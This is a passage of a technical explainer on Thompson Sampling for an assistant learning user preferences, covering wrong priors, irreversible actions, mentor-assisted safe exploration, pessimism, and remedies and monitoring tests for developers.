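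These results are encouraging, but the unknown reward in the game was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The blend also moved straight towards the true behaviour, a direction developers don't know. The theorem assumes that the data single out one reward function, so it doesn't cover the impatient user. For discounting, the guarantee can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.98, Hong and colleagues' bound on the divergence is 400 nats.

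There are also good reasons not to apply the pessimistic results to every assistant. In the bandit version of the correspondence example, actions don't affect later rounds, so an error about discounting does no harm. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong value of β is also harmless because it doesn't change the ranking of policies. Their distance measure also ignores scale, so it counts a reversed preference as the largest possible error even when the person barely cares and loses very little from it.

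A bandit agent only needs to identify the best action. The polite user clicks "fine" 80 percent of the time for an action worth 0.3. If she clicks it 95 percent of the time for an action worth 0.8, the assistant overrates both but still chooses the better one. It learns more slowly because the click rates differ by only 15 percentage points. Politeness becomes a serious problem when it depends on the action, for example if she never criticizes a reply that has already been sent.

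### Which errors could further feedback reveal?

For each suspected error, developers can compare what the user would do if the error were real with what the assistant predicts. If the two differ, more feedback of the same kind can reveal the error, as long as somebody checks that feedback against the predictions. If they are the same, the developers need a different kind of evidence.

| Source of error | What is wrong | Evidence that could reveal it |
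|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | Prior excludes the truth | Different ratings for actions that look identical to the agent |
| Short-sightedness or false beliefs | Likelihood | Her ratings after she has experienced the consequences |
| Means rated as ends | Likelihood | Ratings of finished results |
| Options she never considered | Likelihood | A choice the assistant thought impossible, or a new choice with every option in view |
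| Values that change | Prior excludes the truth | Recent results that are worse than predicted |
| People who differ | Prior excludes the truth | The same data separated by person |
| Errors shared by an ensemble | Approximate posterior underweights or excludes the truth | New human ratings of the responses the agent now produces |
| Values and biases that fit the same choices | Possibly nothing | Only evidence in which the bias is absent or different |

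Thompson Sampling won't seek out most of this evidence, so the developers have to plan these tests themselves.

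## Harm that expected regret does not capture

If the developers have avoided all these errors, the prior matches the assistant's users, the model contains what each of them values, and the assistant observes the reward itself. Bubeck and Liu's upper bound on expected regret then applies, as does Russo and Van Roy's tighter one, which is 339 for 10 actions and 10,000 rounds. An assistant can stay within both bounds and still do serious harm.

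### Large losses behind a low average

Bubeck and Sellke describe a case with losses that change over time, in which Thompson Sampling has very high regret half the time even though its prior is correct. For the first third of the run, action 1 loses 1 unit per round and action 2 loses nothing. A coin toss then determines the losses for the remaining rounds. On heads, neither action loses anything more. On tails, action 2 loses 1 unit per round and action 1 loses nothing. The best single action for the whole run is therefore action 2 on heads and action 1 on tails.

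In the first third, Thompson Sampling takes action 1 half the time because action 1 has an even chance of being the best for the whole run, although it is known to lose 1 unit each time during that period. In a run of 10,000 rounds, this loses about 1,667 units. If the coin lands heads, the regret is also about 1,667. If it lands tails, always taking action 1 would have lost 3,333 units, so the regret is about −1,667, and the average over the two outcomes is close to zero.

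The user loses about 1,667 units in either case. An agent with the same prior could have limited the loss to at most 1 unit by taking action 2 until that action first caused a loss, then switching.

When rewards stay fixed, regret is never negative, so good runs can't cancel out bad ones in this way. The probability of losing more than 339/δ is therefore at most δ, which generalizes the earlier result that at most a tenth of users lose more than 3,390. For δ = 1 percent, 339/δ is about 33,900, more than the user could lose.

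Some algorithms have much lower limits for unlucky runs. Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, compare Thompson Sampling with an algorithm that, like MOSS, takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate. That algorithm's limit grows only with log(1/δ). They improve the factor for Thompson Sampling from 1/δ to 1/√δ and prove that it can't be logarithmic in general. If we apply the three factors to the same starting value of 339, the limits for δ = 1 percent are about 33,900 for 1/δ, 3,390 for 1/√δ and 1,560 for log(1/δ).

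Their counterexample has two actions whose values are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of one half. It depends on runs in which both values are extremely high, at least 12 for n = 10,000, and action 2 is better by at least 1. An agent that tries action 1 first and finds it is worth 12 expects action 2 to be worth only 6, with a standard deviation of about 0.9, so it almost never tries action 2. Such runs are extremely rare. The proof guarantees only that their probability is at least a constant divided by n¹⁷, and Takeno and Iwazaki say that this need not make Thompson Sampling unstable in practice. The example also requires rewards with no upper limit.

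### Actions that cannot be undone

A bandit offers the same actions with the same average rewards in every round, whatever the agent did before. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example with two environments where this doesn't hold. In the first, one action earns 1 per round, and the other leads to a state where the agent can only earn 0 from then on. In the second, the actions swap roles.

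An agent that doesn't know which of two environments it is in can't find out safely. If both are equally likely, its first action is wrong half the time, so every algorithm loses an average of n/2. The prior is correct in this example, but it doesn't identify the agent's environment.

Thompson Sampling can choose an action that does permanent harm even when the prior assigns that harm a high probability. Suppose one of the ten ways of handling correspondence begins by sharing the user's whole mail archive with her colleagues. For 1 percent of users this is the best way, worth 0.9 per round, while the next best is worth 0.8. For the other 99 percent, it destroys the trust of the people they write to, and every way of handling their mail is worth 0 from then on. The prior matches these percentages, and the assistant cannot learn which kind of user it has from any other action.

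In each round, the assistant has a 1 percent chance of drawing the hypothesis that sharing is best. On average it shares the archive in round 100, and a user harmed by this loses about 7,920 units. The average regret over all users is about 7,840, above Bubeck and Liu's bound of 4,427. The bound doesn't apply here because sharing the archive changes later rewards. An assistant that never shared an archive would have an average regret of 10.

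*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) identifies a condition that rules out such traps. The paper studies an agent that draws an environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then repeats the process. It proves that the agent's average regret per round goes to zero if the true environment is in the model and is recoverable. Suppose an agent follows even the worst policy up to round t and then switches to the best one. The environment is recoverable if the gap between the future reward this agent can expect and what it could expect had it followed the best policy from the start shrinks to zero as t grows.

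The mail archive example fails this condition, which also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If the agent always looks the same distance ahead, the environment must allow faster and faster recovery over time. The result also gives no rate, so it sets no limit on regret over 10,000 rounds.

Leike and colleagues also prove that the agent's behaviour becomes close to optimal even without recoverability, but they warn against relying on this, because once an agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad and therefore all optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) covers agents with a stronger property, strong asymptotic optimality. It shows that, under a mild assumption, such an agent eventually makes every conceivable event, including its own destruction, either happen or become impossible. Leike and colleagues show that Thompson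 Sampling doesn't always have this property, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

Some regret bounds for agents whose actions have lasting effects exclude traps, because they compare the agent with the best policy from its current state. By that measure, the assistant has no further regret once it has shared the archive, because nothing it does afterwards makes any difference. Anyone assessing such a bound needs to know whether the comparison starts from the agent's current state or from the beginning.

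### Asking for help

An agent can learn about a trap without entering it if it has an advisor who already knows the danger. Kosoy adds such an advisor to Thompson Sampling. The agent draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy under it, but before each action it checks every hypothesis that is still plausible. If at least one of them implies that the advisor would never take that action, the agent lets the advisor act instead.

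Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and takes the best action with at least some small probability. If the agent effectively plans for n rounds, regret then grows as n^(3/4) and the number of requests as n^(1/4). For n = 10,000, these terms equal 1,000 and 10, but the limit on regret also contains a factor of N^(3/2) for N hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses that factor is 1,000, so the limit is far above the largest possible loss. The agent also discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, so it may ignore a danger that it considers very unlikely.

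Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that ordinary regret is the wrong measure if a single mistake can be fatal. They define the reward in each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and multiply these probabilities instead of adding them. If a perfectly safe action is always available, an agent with a total regret of 5 has less than a 1 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, because the product of the probabilities is at most e⁻⁵. Average regret per round can therefore go to zero even when catastrophe is nearly certain.

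Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor to show it what to do in the current situation. They assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. They show that, under this assumption alone, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

The proof divides the possible situations into many segments, each with its own safe action, so the mentor's answer in one segment reveals nothing about the others. With 1,000 segments, each wrong action has on average about a 1 in 4,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks the mentor 100 times in 10,000 rounds has to guess in at least 900 segments and is wrong about 4,500 times, so its chance of causing a catastrophe is about two in three.

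The result becomes positive if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online problems. The agent then follows whichever policies best match the mentor's earlier answers, and it asks the mentor when the current situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor took the proposed action. The share of rounds in which it asks goes to zero, and so does the amount by which its chance of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's.

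They go to zero slowly. If 10 numbers describe each situation, the upper bound on the number of questions in n rounds grows as n^(41/42). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is about 8,000 questions in 10,000 rounds.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the method to agents that must also earn reward. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place but faces the results of the mentor's own actions, not the agent's, so an agent in a trap keeps accumulating regret. Regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than n, but with 10 dimensions the main factor in the bounds is still about 6,600 for n = 10,000. The agent also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

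### Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) also has a mentor but uses the posterior differently. It collects hypotheses, starting with the most probable, until together they hold more than a share β of the posterior. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across these hypotheses. In the archive example, it would never share the archive, because the hypothesis that sharing ruins everything has 99 percent of the weight.

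The agent defers to the mentor when it samples a hypothesis under which the mentor would do sufficiently better than the agent's own pessimistic plan. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops deferring.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has told it that the event would be bad. For any such event, they consider a copy of the true environment in which all reward stops once the event happens. The copy and the true environment make identical predictions until then, so no earlier evidence can distinguish them. If the copy stays among the hypotheses the agent considers, the agent will avoid the event or defer to the mentor.

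If w is the prior weight of this copy, the probability that the agent never causes the event by itself is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w.

Suppose the prior gives the truth a probability of 0.001 and the copy a probability of 0.0001. A 99 percent guarantee then requires β to be at least 0.999999. If the prior excludes the copy, there is no guarantee. The proof uses the same property of 1/pₜ as Liu and Li's results on underweighted truths, so a pessimistic agent still depends on its prior. Computing the policy is also intractable except for very simple sets of hypotheses.

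### When one action can cost 1,000 units

On a reward scale from 0 to 1, a disaster can look like an ordinary mistake, even when every action stays available. Suppose one of the ten ways of handling correspondence can lose the user 1,000 units in a single round, for example by paying a fraudulent invoice, while the other nine are still worth between 0 and 1. Rewards now range from −1,000 to 1, so we multiply each bound by 1,001.

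| | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Liu's bound | 4,427 | 4.4 million |
| Russo and Van Roy's bound | 339 | 340,000 |
| Largest possible loss | 10,000 | 10 million |

Russo and Van Roy's bound is still 3.4 percent of the largest possible loss. But it now allows about 340 disasters, and the loss from them would be 34 times what the user could gain from perfect service over the whole run.

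The bound also no longer ensures that the assistant learns anything about her ordinary preferences. An assistant that always chose a way worth 0.3 over one worth 0.8 would lose 5,000 units, only 1.5 percent of what the bound allows.

Disasters can be hard to learn about because they are rare. Suppose paying invoices automatically is worth 0.9 to her, except that one time in 1,000 she loses 1,000 units. Its average value is about −0.1, so it is worse than doing nothing. After 100 tries, there is a 90 percent chance that nothing has gone wrong. Even about 700 tries without a disaster only halve the odds that the action carries this risk rather than being completely safe.

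Thompson Sampling never takes an action that is second-best under every hypothesis, which can lose it a lot of reward. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one safe action is worth slightly less than 1, while one of many uncertain actions is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. With 1,000 uncertain actions, 1,000 rounds and a safe action worth 0.99, Thompson Sampling loses about 500 units of reward on average while it looks for the best action, compared with 10 for an agent that always takes the safe action.

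### When mistakes are cheap

Thompson Sampling does better than the cautious agent in that example if we count mistakes instead of losses. It fails to take the best action about 500 times, while the cautious agent fails 1,000 times. Sellke and Valiant also count mistakes in their guarantee that Thompson Sampling makes at most twice as many as any other policy. Their guarantee doesn't cover Leike and colleagues' example, because the actions there aren't independent.

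The factor of 2 comes from the agent's random draws. Suppose action 1 is the better of two actions with probability 0.9, and the agent learns nothing from the results. An agent that always takes action 1 is wrong 10 percent of the time, while Thompson Sampling is wrong 18 percent of the time because it takes action 2 in a tenth of the rounds. The ratio approaches 2 as the agent's confidence grows.

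The theorem also holds if later rounds count for less, or if the run ends at a random time the agent doesn't know in advance. An action's results may even change each time the agent takes it, as long as taking it doesn't affect other actions. Sharing the mail archive breaks this condition because it changes the results of other actions.

The guarantee is strong for an assistant whose mistakes are all small. Suppose the best possible policy would make 100 mistakes on average, and no mistake loses more than 0.5 units. Thompson Sampling then loses at most 100 units over the whole run. If a mistake can lose 1,000 units, the bound rises to 200,000 units.

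Many errors about preferences do little harm. If a reply arrives an hour late or the user has to rewrite a draft, she loses little, and the assistant can do better the next day. Excessive caution also does harm, because an assistant that took only actions it already knew to be acceptable would never find a better way to do a task. If ten bad tries, each losing 0.5 units, lead the assistant from a way worth 0.3 to one worth 0.8, the user loses 5 units and gains nearly 5,000 over later tasks.

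### Who pays for a bad try?

For each action the assistant might try, developers can ask whether it can be undone and who would be harmed if it went wrong.

| Action the assistant might try | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply and wait for approval | Yes, by deleting the draft | The user, who loses a few seconds |
| Reply in a daily batch | Yes, from the next day | The user and people waiting for an answer |
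| Send a reply without approval | Only by sending a correction | The user and the recipient |
| Pay an invoice | Sometimes | The user, perhaps heavily |
| Share the mail archive | No | The user in every later round, and everyone who wrote to her |

A regret bound is most informative about the first two rows. It counts only the reward in the model, so if that reward is the user's satisfaction, harm to a recipient doesn't count unless the user minds it.

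The harm can also fall unevenly among users. If a company's assistant learns from all its users together, its early mistakes harm the first users, while later users benefit from what it learned. Suppose it needs 20 tries to learn that an action is harmful, each on a different user, and each try does 1,000 units of harm. Averaged over a million users, that is 0.02 units per person, but 20 people have each suffered 1,000.

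## Choosing a safeguard against a wrong prior

Most safeguards address only one fault. If the prior gives a user's values too little weight, developers can change the prior or make the assistant explore more than it would by following its posterior. If the prior excludes her values, or the assistant misreads her reactions, extra exploration mostly produces data that the model can't use, so developers have to change the model.

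### Mixing in a diffuse prior

Developers can make the simplest change before the assistant starts. They keep most of the original prior and spread the rest evenly over a list of rival hypotheses. Suppose the original prior gives θ* a probability of 0.001, and the developers move 10 percent of the weight to ten rivals, one of which is θ*. Its new probability is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109.

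| With K = 10 and n = 10,000 | Original prior | Mixed prior |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight of θ* | 0.001 | 0.0109 |
| Limit for this user, 339 divided by p | 339,000 | 31,100 |
| Rounds before that limit is below n | 11.5 million | 97,000 |
| √(n/p), ignoring constants | 3,162 | 958 |
| Average regret limit if the original prior was right | 339 | 377 |

This user's limit is 11 times lower but still more than the 10,000 she could lose. The developers would have to give the ten rivals about a third of the weight to bring it below 10,000.

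The gain is easier to see in the hard case from Liu and Li, where holding messages for review reveals nothing. If every immediate reply succeeded, the assistant would reach even odds after about 260 rounds instead of 2,700, and the user would lose about 27 units instead of 300.

If the original prior was right, mixing raises the bound on average regret over that prior only from 339 to 339/0.9, or 377, because the mixture gives every hypothesis at least 90 percent of its original weight. The total variation distance between the two priors can be as high as 0.1, and at that distance the bound from Simchowitz and colleagues gives no information from round 5 onwards.

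Mixing weakens the guarantee more when the original prior is confident. Suppose that prior puts 99.9 percent of its weight on action 1 being best, and each of the ten rival hypotheses has a different best action. Mixing then raises the entropy bound on regret from about 20 to about 176. The actual loss can be far smaller. If each hypothesis assigns a value of 0.8 to its best action and 0.3 to the others, a user who does prefer action 1 loses about 0.3 units, because the assistant quickly discards the rivals.

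### Trying every action at a minimum rate

Developers can also keep the prior and make the assistant take each action in some minimum share of rounds. In Liu and Li's hard case, the assistant needs about 68 immediate replies to overturn its belief. If it sends one in at least 5 percent of rounds, it reaches 68 within about 1,400 rounds on average, and the user loses about 150 units in that time. If the original belief was right, she loses about 56 units to the forced replies over the whole run.

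Liu and Li discuss a related algorithm, EXP4, which weights hypotheses by their past performance and has a parameter γ for how often it tries each action at random. Ignoring constants, its regret for one user is at most

Knγ + log(1/p)/γ.

For p = 0.001, the best γ is about 0.8 percent and the sum is about 1,660. Half of that comes from the forced tries, which the assistant makes even if its prior is right. Liu and Li leave open whether a version of Thompson Sampling that explores more could still benefit fully from a good prior.

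A minimum rate for trying each action does little to help an agent whose hypotheses are all false. In the self-confirming example from *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, the agent can settle on an action worth 0.2 when the other is worth 0.6. The evidence counts against its false belief overall only if it takes the better action in more than 25 percent of rounds, so a minimum rate of 5 percent would not be enough. Ten forced tries would still show the developers that the neglected action does far better than the agent predicts.

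Developers should set a minimum rate only for actions that somebody can undo. If the assistant had to share the mail archive at some minimum rate, it would eventually do so and cause the harm that the minimum was supposed to help it avoid.

### Widening the posterior

When an action's value is a weighted sum of d features, Thompson Sampling usually keeps a normal distribution over the weights. Hamidi and Bayati (2020) show in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* that this version can fail for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with d if the prior or the assumed noise level is wrong. In one of their examples, it fails because the observations are less noisy than assumed.

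In another example, the agent has only three options: do nothing, which is worth 0, take a bad action, or take a good one. The bad action has 400 features that lower its value, and the good action has the same 400 plus 800 that raise its value. The agent's prior centres every weight on 0, but the true weights centre on 1, so the bad action is worth about −20 and the good action about 20.

In a quarter of runs, the agent tries the bad action first. The terrible result also lowers its estimate for the good action, which shares those 400 features, to about −10. That is more than six standard deviations below 0, so the agent draws a hypothesis that favours the good action about once in eight billion rounds. In the other rounds it does nothing, so it gets no new information.

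The remedy is to draw from a wider distribution than the posterior, with the same centre but a standard deviation ι times as large. With ι = 6, the agent in this example would favour the good action in about one round in seven. Hamidi and Bayati report that Agrawal and Goyal, and later Abeille and Lazaric, proved a regret bound that holds for every fixed environment when ι is about √d. The bound grows as d√(dn), apart from logarithmic factors.

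The factor of √d comes from the direction of the agent's error. A draw has to make up for the error in the agent's estimate of the best action. If the agent's overall error points in a random direction, only about 1/√d of it affects that estimate, and an ordinary draw is often large enough. A wrong prior can point the whole error at the best action, and the draw then has to be √d times larger.

Widening by too little may barely help. The regret bound in *A General Theory of the Stochastic Linear Bandit and Its Applications* (2020) contains the factor 1/√Φ(−ρ/ι), where ρ is the largest plausible error, measured in standard deviations, ι is the widening factor, and Φ is the normal distribution function. This term is about 2.5 if ι equals ρ, but about 1,900 if ι is a fifth of ρ.

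Widening the posterior causes unnecessary exploration when the prior was fine. With 100 features, the guaranteed regret rate is ten times the rate for ordinary Thompson Sampling with a correct prior. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, prove a lower bound with the same dependence on the number of features, so the extra regret is not just a weakness of the proofs. Hamidi and Bayati reduce it by widening fully only when the agent is much more uncertain in some directions than in others. In their simulations with 50 features, this version's regret was much closer to ordinary Thompson Sampling's than to the fully widened version's.

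### Favouring hypotheses that promise more

Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, changes the weights of the hypotheses instead of the width of the distribution. In every round, each hypothesis gains a bonus for the value of its best action. After rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the weight of θ is proportional to

π₀(θ) × exp( Σₛ [ λ · maxₐ μ(a, θ) − η · (μ(aₛ, θ) − rₛ)² ] ),

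with the best value capped at 1. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary Thompson Sampling with normally distributed rewards.

Zhang's motivating example has two actions and, say, 1,000 equally likely hypotheses. Action 1 is worth 0.5 under all of them. Action 2 is worth 1 under the true hypothesis and less than 0.5 under the others. Ordinary Thompson Sampling learns nothing until it draws the true hypothesis, which takes 1,000 rounds on average. With λ = 0.01, the bonus raises the true hypothesis's log odds by 0.005 per round, even though the rewards from action 1 don't distinguish the hypotheses, and the algorithm first tries action 2 after about 300 rounds on average.

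For N equally likely hypotheses, Zhang proves that regret is at most

4√((K + 2) n log N).

This covers each hypothesis separately. With N = 1,000, K = 10 and n = 10,000, the limit is about 3,640, compared with 339,000 from dividing the entropy bound by 0.001. The same argument works for unequal priors, with log(1/p) in place of log N, if the developers set λ for the smallest p they want to cover. However, MOSS has a limit of 5,385 without any hypotheses. A developer who adds the bonus is relying on the prior to do better than that in practice.

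The bonus also makes sampling harder, because it rules out the simple formulas available for some priors. Zhang's simulation uses an approximate method that makes t small updates in round t, which would total about 50 million over 10,000 rounds. The theorem also requires η to be at most 0.25, an eighth of the value that Bayes' rule gives for normal rewards with variance ¼, so each observation counts for less.

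The bonus is dangerous when an action can do lasting harm. If sharing the mail archive has a value of 0.9 under one hypothesis but is disastrous under the others, the bonus makes the assistant more likely to share it.

### Learning the prior from earlier users

A company with many users can learn the prior from their data instead of guessing it. In a method that Kveton and colleagues introduced in 2021, the agent keeps a distribution over possible priors. For each new user, it draws a prior at random from this distribution, runs Thompson Sampling with it for n rounds, and uses the results to update the distribution. Li, Liang and Xie (2024), in *Modified Meta-Thompson Sampling for Linear Bandits and Its Bayes Regret Analysis*, replace the random draw with the current best estimate of the prior's mean.

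The agent learns only the average user's values. It must already know how much users vary around that average and how noisy the rewards are, and it must start with a correct distribution over priors.

For m users with n rounds each, the regret bound of Kveton and colleagues includes a term of about √m · n² for learning the prior, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is n²/√m per user, which is below the largest possible regret of n only when m exceeds n². A news site that makes ten recommendations per visitor would need about 100 visitors to reach that point, and an assistant that runs for 10,000 rounds would need about 100 million users. The 2024 paper replaces n² with √n by also assuming that every possible sequence of actions keeps producing information about all the features. It describes the remaining regret from learning the prior as growing more slowly than m, but its theorem contains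 a term proportional to m because the bound on the error in the estimated mean levels off above zero.

*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* replaces the explicit prior with a generative model trained on earlier tasks. At each decision, the model fills in all the results the agent hasn't seen, and the agent takes the action that looks best in the completed data. The model affects the regret bound only through its prediction loss on earlier tasks, which developers can estimate before release.

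A learned prior can still fit an unusual user poorly. If 2 percent of users want to approve every reply and the company learns this share exactly, the limit for that group is 339/0.02, or about 17,000. If new users differ from earlier ones, the old data can do lasting damage, as in the simulations by Prevost and colleagues in which regret grew linearly.

### When the model leaves out the truth

None of these remedies reliably helps a user whose values match no hypothesis. The most direct fix is to add hypotheses, which developers can do without knowing what they missed. They can give 10 percent of the prior to a component that treats each action's value as a separate unknown with a flat prior. If the assistant observes success or failure, this component puts weight near every possible set of values. The entropy bound, divided by 0.1, then limits average regret over the users this component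 describes to 3,390, although a particular user's regret can be higher. As with the ten rivals, the limit for users who fit the original prior rises only to 377.

To correct a false likelihood, developers have to add hypotheses about how a user reacts and collect evidence that can distinguish between them, because adding hypotheses about her values does not correct it.

A model can also be nearly right. If one hypothesis is within δ of the true value of every action, Zhang's bound gains an extra term of

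12√(K + 2) · δn.

With ten actions, this is about 0.42 per round for δ = 0.01, or 4,160 over 10,000 rounds. When the 3,640 for 1,000 hypotheses is added, the total limit is below 10,000 only if δ is less than about 0.015. The term grows in proportion to n, so more data never removes it. But it is only an upper limit, and the actual regret can be lower because a slightly false model can still lead to the best action.

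Tempering, a gentler change, raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1, so each observation moves the agent's beliefs less. Jaiswal and colleagues show that in linear models with normal rewards this amounts to widening the posterior. Their guarantee requires the prior to put enough weight near the truth, so it does not cover a prior that excludes the truth.

Tempering slows the growth of false confidence but doesn't change the direction of the evidence, so the user loses as much as before under a self-defeating model. In the self-confirming case, tempering's effect depends on where the agent starts. The table gives the chance that the agent settles on the better action, calculated with the earlier continuous-time approximation.

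| Initial belief in the better hypothesis | Full updates | Updates scaled to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 94% |
| 10% | 54% | 15% |

Tempering makes each update smaller, so the agent follows the average drift more closely. If the agent starts below the 25 percent threshold, that drift leads away from the better hypothesis. An agent with a bad prior needs a lucky run of results to recover, and tempering makes such a run less likely to be enough.

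### Choosing among several learners

Developers who can't agree on a model can run several. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* describes an agent that oversees multiple learners, each with its own way of choosing actions. In each round, the overseer draws one set of action values from its posterior and uses it to estimate how much regret each learner has built up. It then lets the learner with the lowest estimate choose the action. A learner with few turns has had little chance to build up regret, so the overseer keeps returning to it.

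If the best learner's regret after t rounds is at most d*√t, the overseer's Bayesian regret is at most about

d*M√n + √(Mn),

ignoring constants and logarithms. With four learners, d* = 5 and n = 10,000, this is about 2,200. But the theorem assumes that the overseer's own prior is correct, and its proof relies on the same exchange between the best choice and the sampled choice as Step 1 of Bubeck and Liu's proof. An overseer meant to protect users from a wrong prior therefore needs a right one for its guarantee.

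In simulations with two actions and four Thompson Sampling learners, an overseer whose prior favoured the wrong action recovered if one learner had the correct prior but performed poorly if none did. Sharing data among the learners helped in every case.

Some older methods need no prior because they choose among learners by comparing their actual rewards. Their bound of d*M√n + d*²√(Mn) holds for individual regret. That bound is about 7,000 in the same example. The regret of these methods depends on having at least one good learner, so they are most useful when one of the learners is MOSS or another algorithm with a guarantee for every user. Choosing among the learners doesn't help if they all treat polite clicks as a sign of satisfaction.

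### Signs of failure while the assistant runs

Developers can watch for three signs that the model is wrong. The calculations here assume that the assistant observes rewards as successes and failures.

**Results that are improbable under the model.** The developers keep a second model in the background, with a separate flat prior for each action. They divide the probability the second model gave to all the results so far by the probability the assistant's model gave them. If the assistant's model and prior are right, the chance that this ratio ever exceeds 100 is at most 1 percent, however often the developers check. For the tolerant user, who is satisfied with 70 percent of immediate replies when the assistant's prior fixes the rate at 80 percent, the ratio passes 100 after about 260 replies. By then she has lost about 52 units, compared with the 2,000 she would otherwise lose over the whole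 run.

Repeated reversals in an assistant's beliefs suggest that its model or prior is wrong. If both are right, an assistant that is 99 percent sure of one hypothesis has about a 1 in 100 chance of becoming 99 percent sure of another, and then about a 1 in 100 chance of switching back. Two complete reversals should therefore happen in only about one run in 10,000, but a self-defeating model produces them repeatedly. A single reversal late in the run may only mean that the user changed her mind.

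**Actions the assistant never tries.** Counting how often the assistant tries each action is a start, but a low count may be justified if the action did badly. The index from Bubeck and Liu's proof distinguishes justified neglect from neglect caused by the prior, because it depends only on the observed rewards. If a neglected action's index stays well above that of the action the assistant keeps taking, the data haven't ruled the neglected action out, and the assistant is avoiding it only because of its beliefs. Summing the gap between the highest index and the chosen action's index over all rounds also gives an estimated limit on the extra term that a wrong prior adds to the regret bound.

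A self-confirming error can pass the first two tests. Suppose the user values immediate replies at exactly 0.8, as the assistant predicts, but values waiting for approval at 0.9. Every result then fits the model, and the assistant's belief never switches.

The third test does flag this case. The developers can then have the assistant draft 20 replies and wait for approval. If its prior put the success rate at 30 percent, about 6 drafts should succeed, but with this user about 18 will. If she had disliked waiting as much as the prior implied, the 20 drafts would have left her 10 units worse off. If nobody can undo the neglected action, the developers should ask the user or an expert about it instead of having the assistant try it.

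All three tests trust the observed reward. If clicks stand in for satisfaction, the developers also need occasional evidence of another kind.

### From fault to remedy

| Fault | First remedy to consider | What it leaves untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Low prior weight on values the developers can list | Mix in a diffuse prior over the list | Values missing from the list |
| The favoured action reveals nothing | Minimum rate of trial for reversible actions, or the Feel-Good bonus | False hypotheses; irreversible harm |
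| Many features and a doubtful prior | Widen the posterior | Values the features can't express |
| A prior that doesn't match the population | Learn it from earlier users | Rare users and new populations |
| No hypothesis matches the user | Add a flat component, or a learner that needs no prior | Misread reactions |
| A false model of the user's reactions | Model the bias and collect a different kind of evidence | Biases that affect all the evidence |
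| A self-confirming belief | Test neglected actions that somebody can undo | Actions too dangerous to test |
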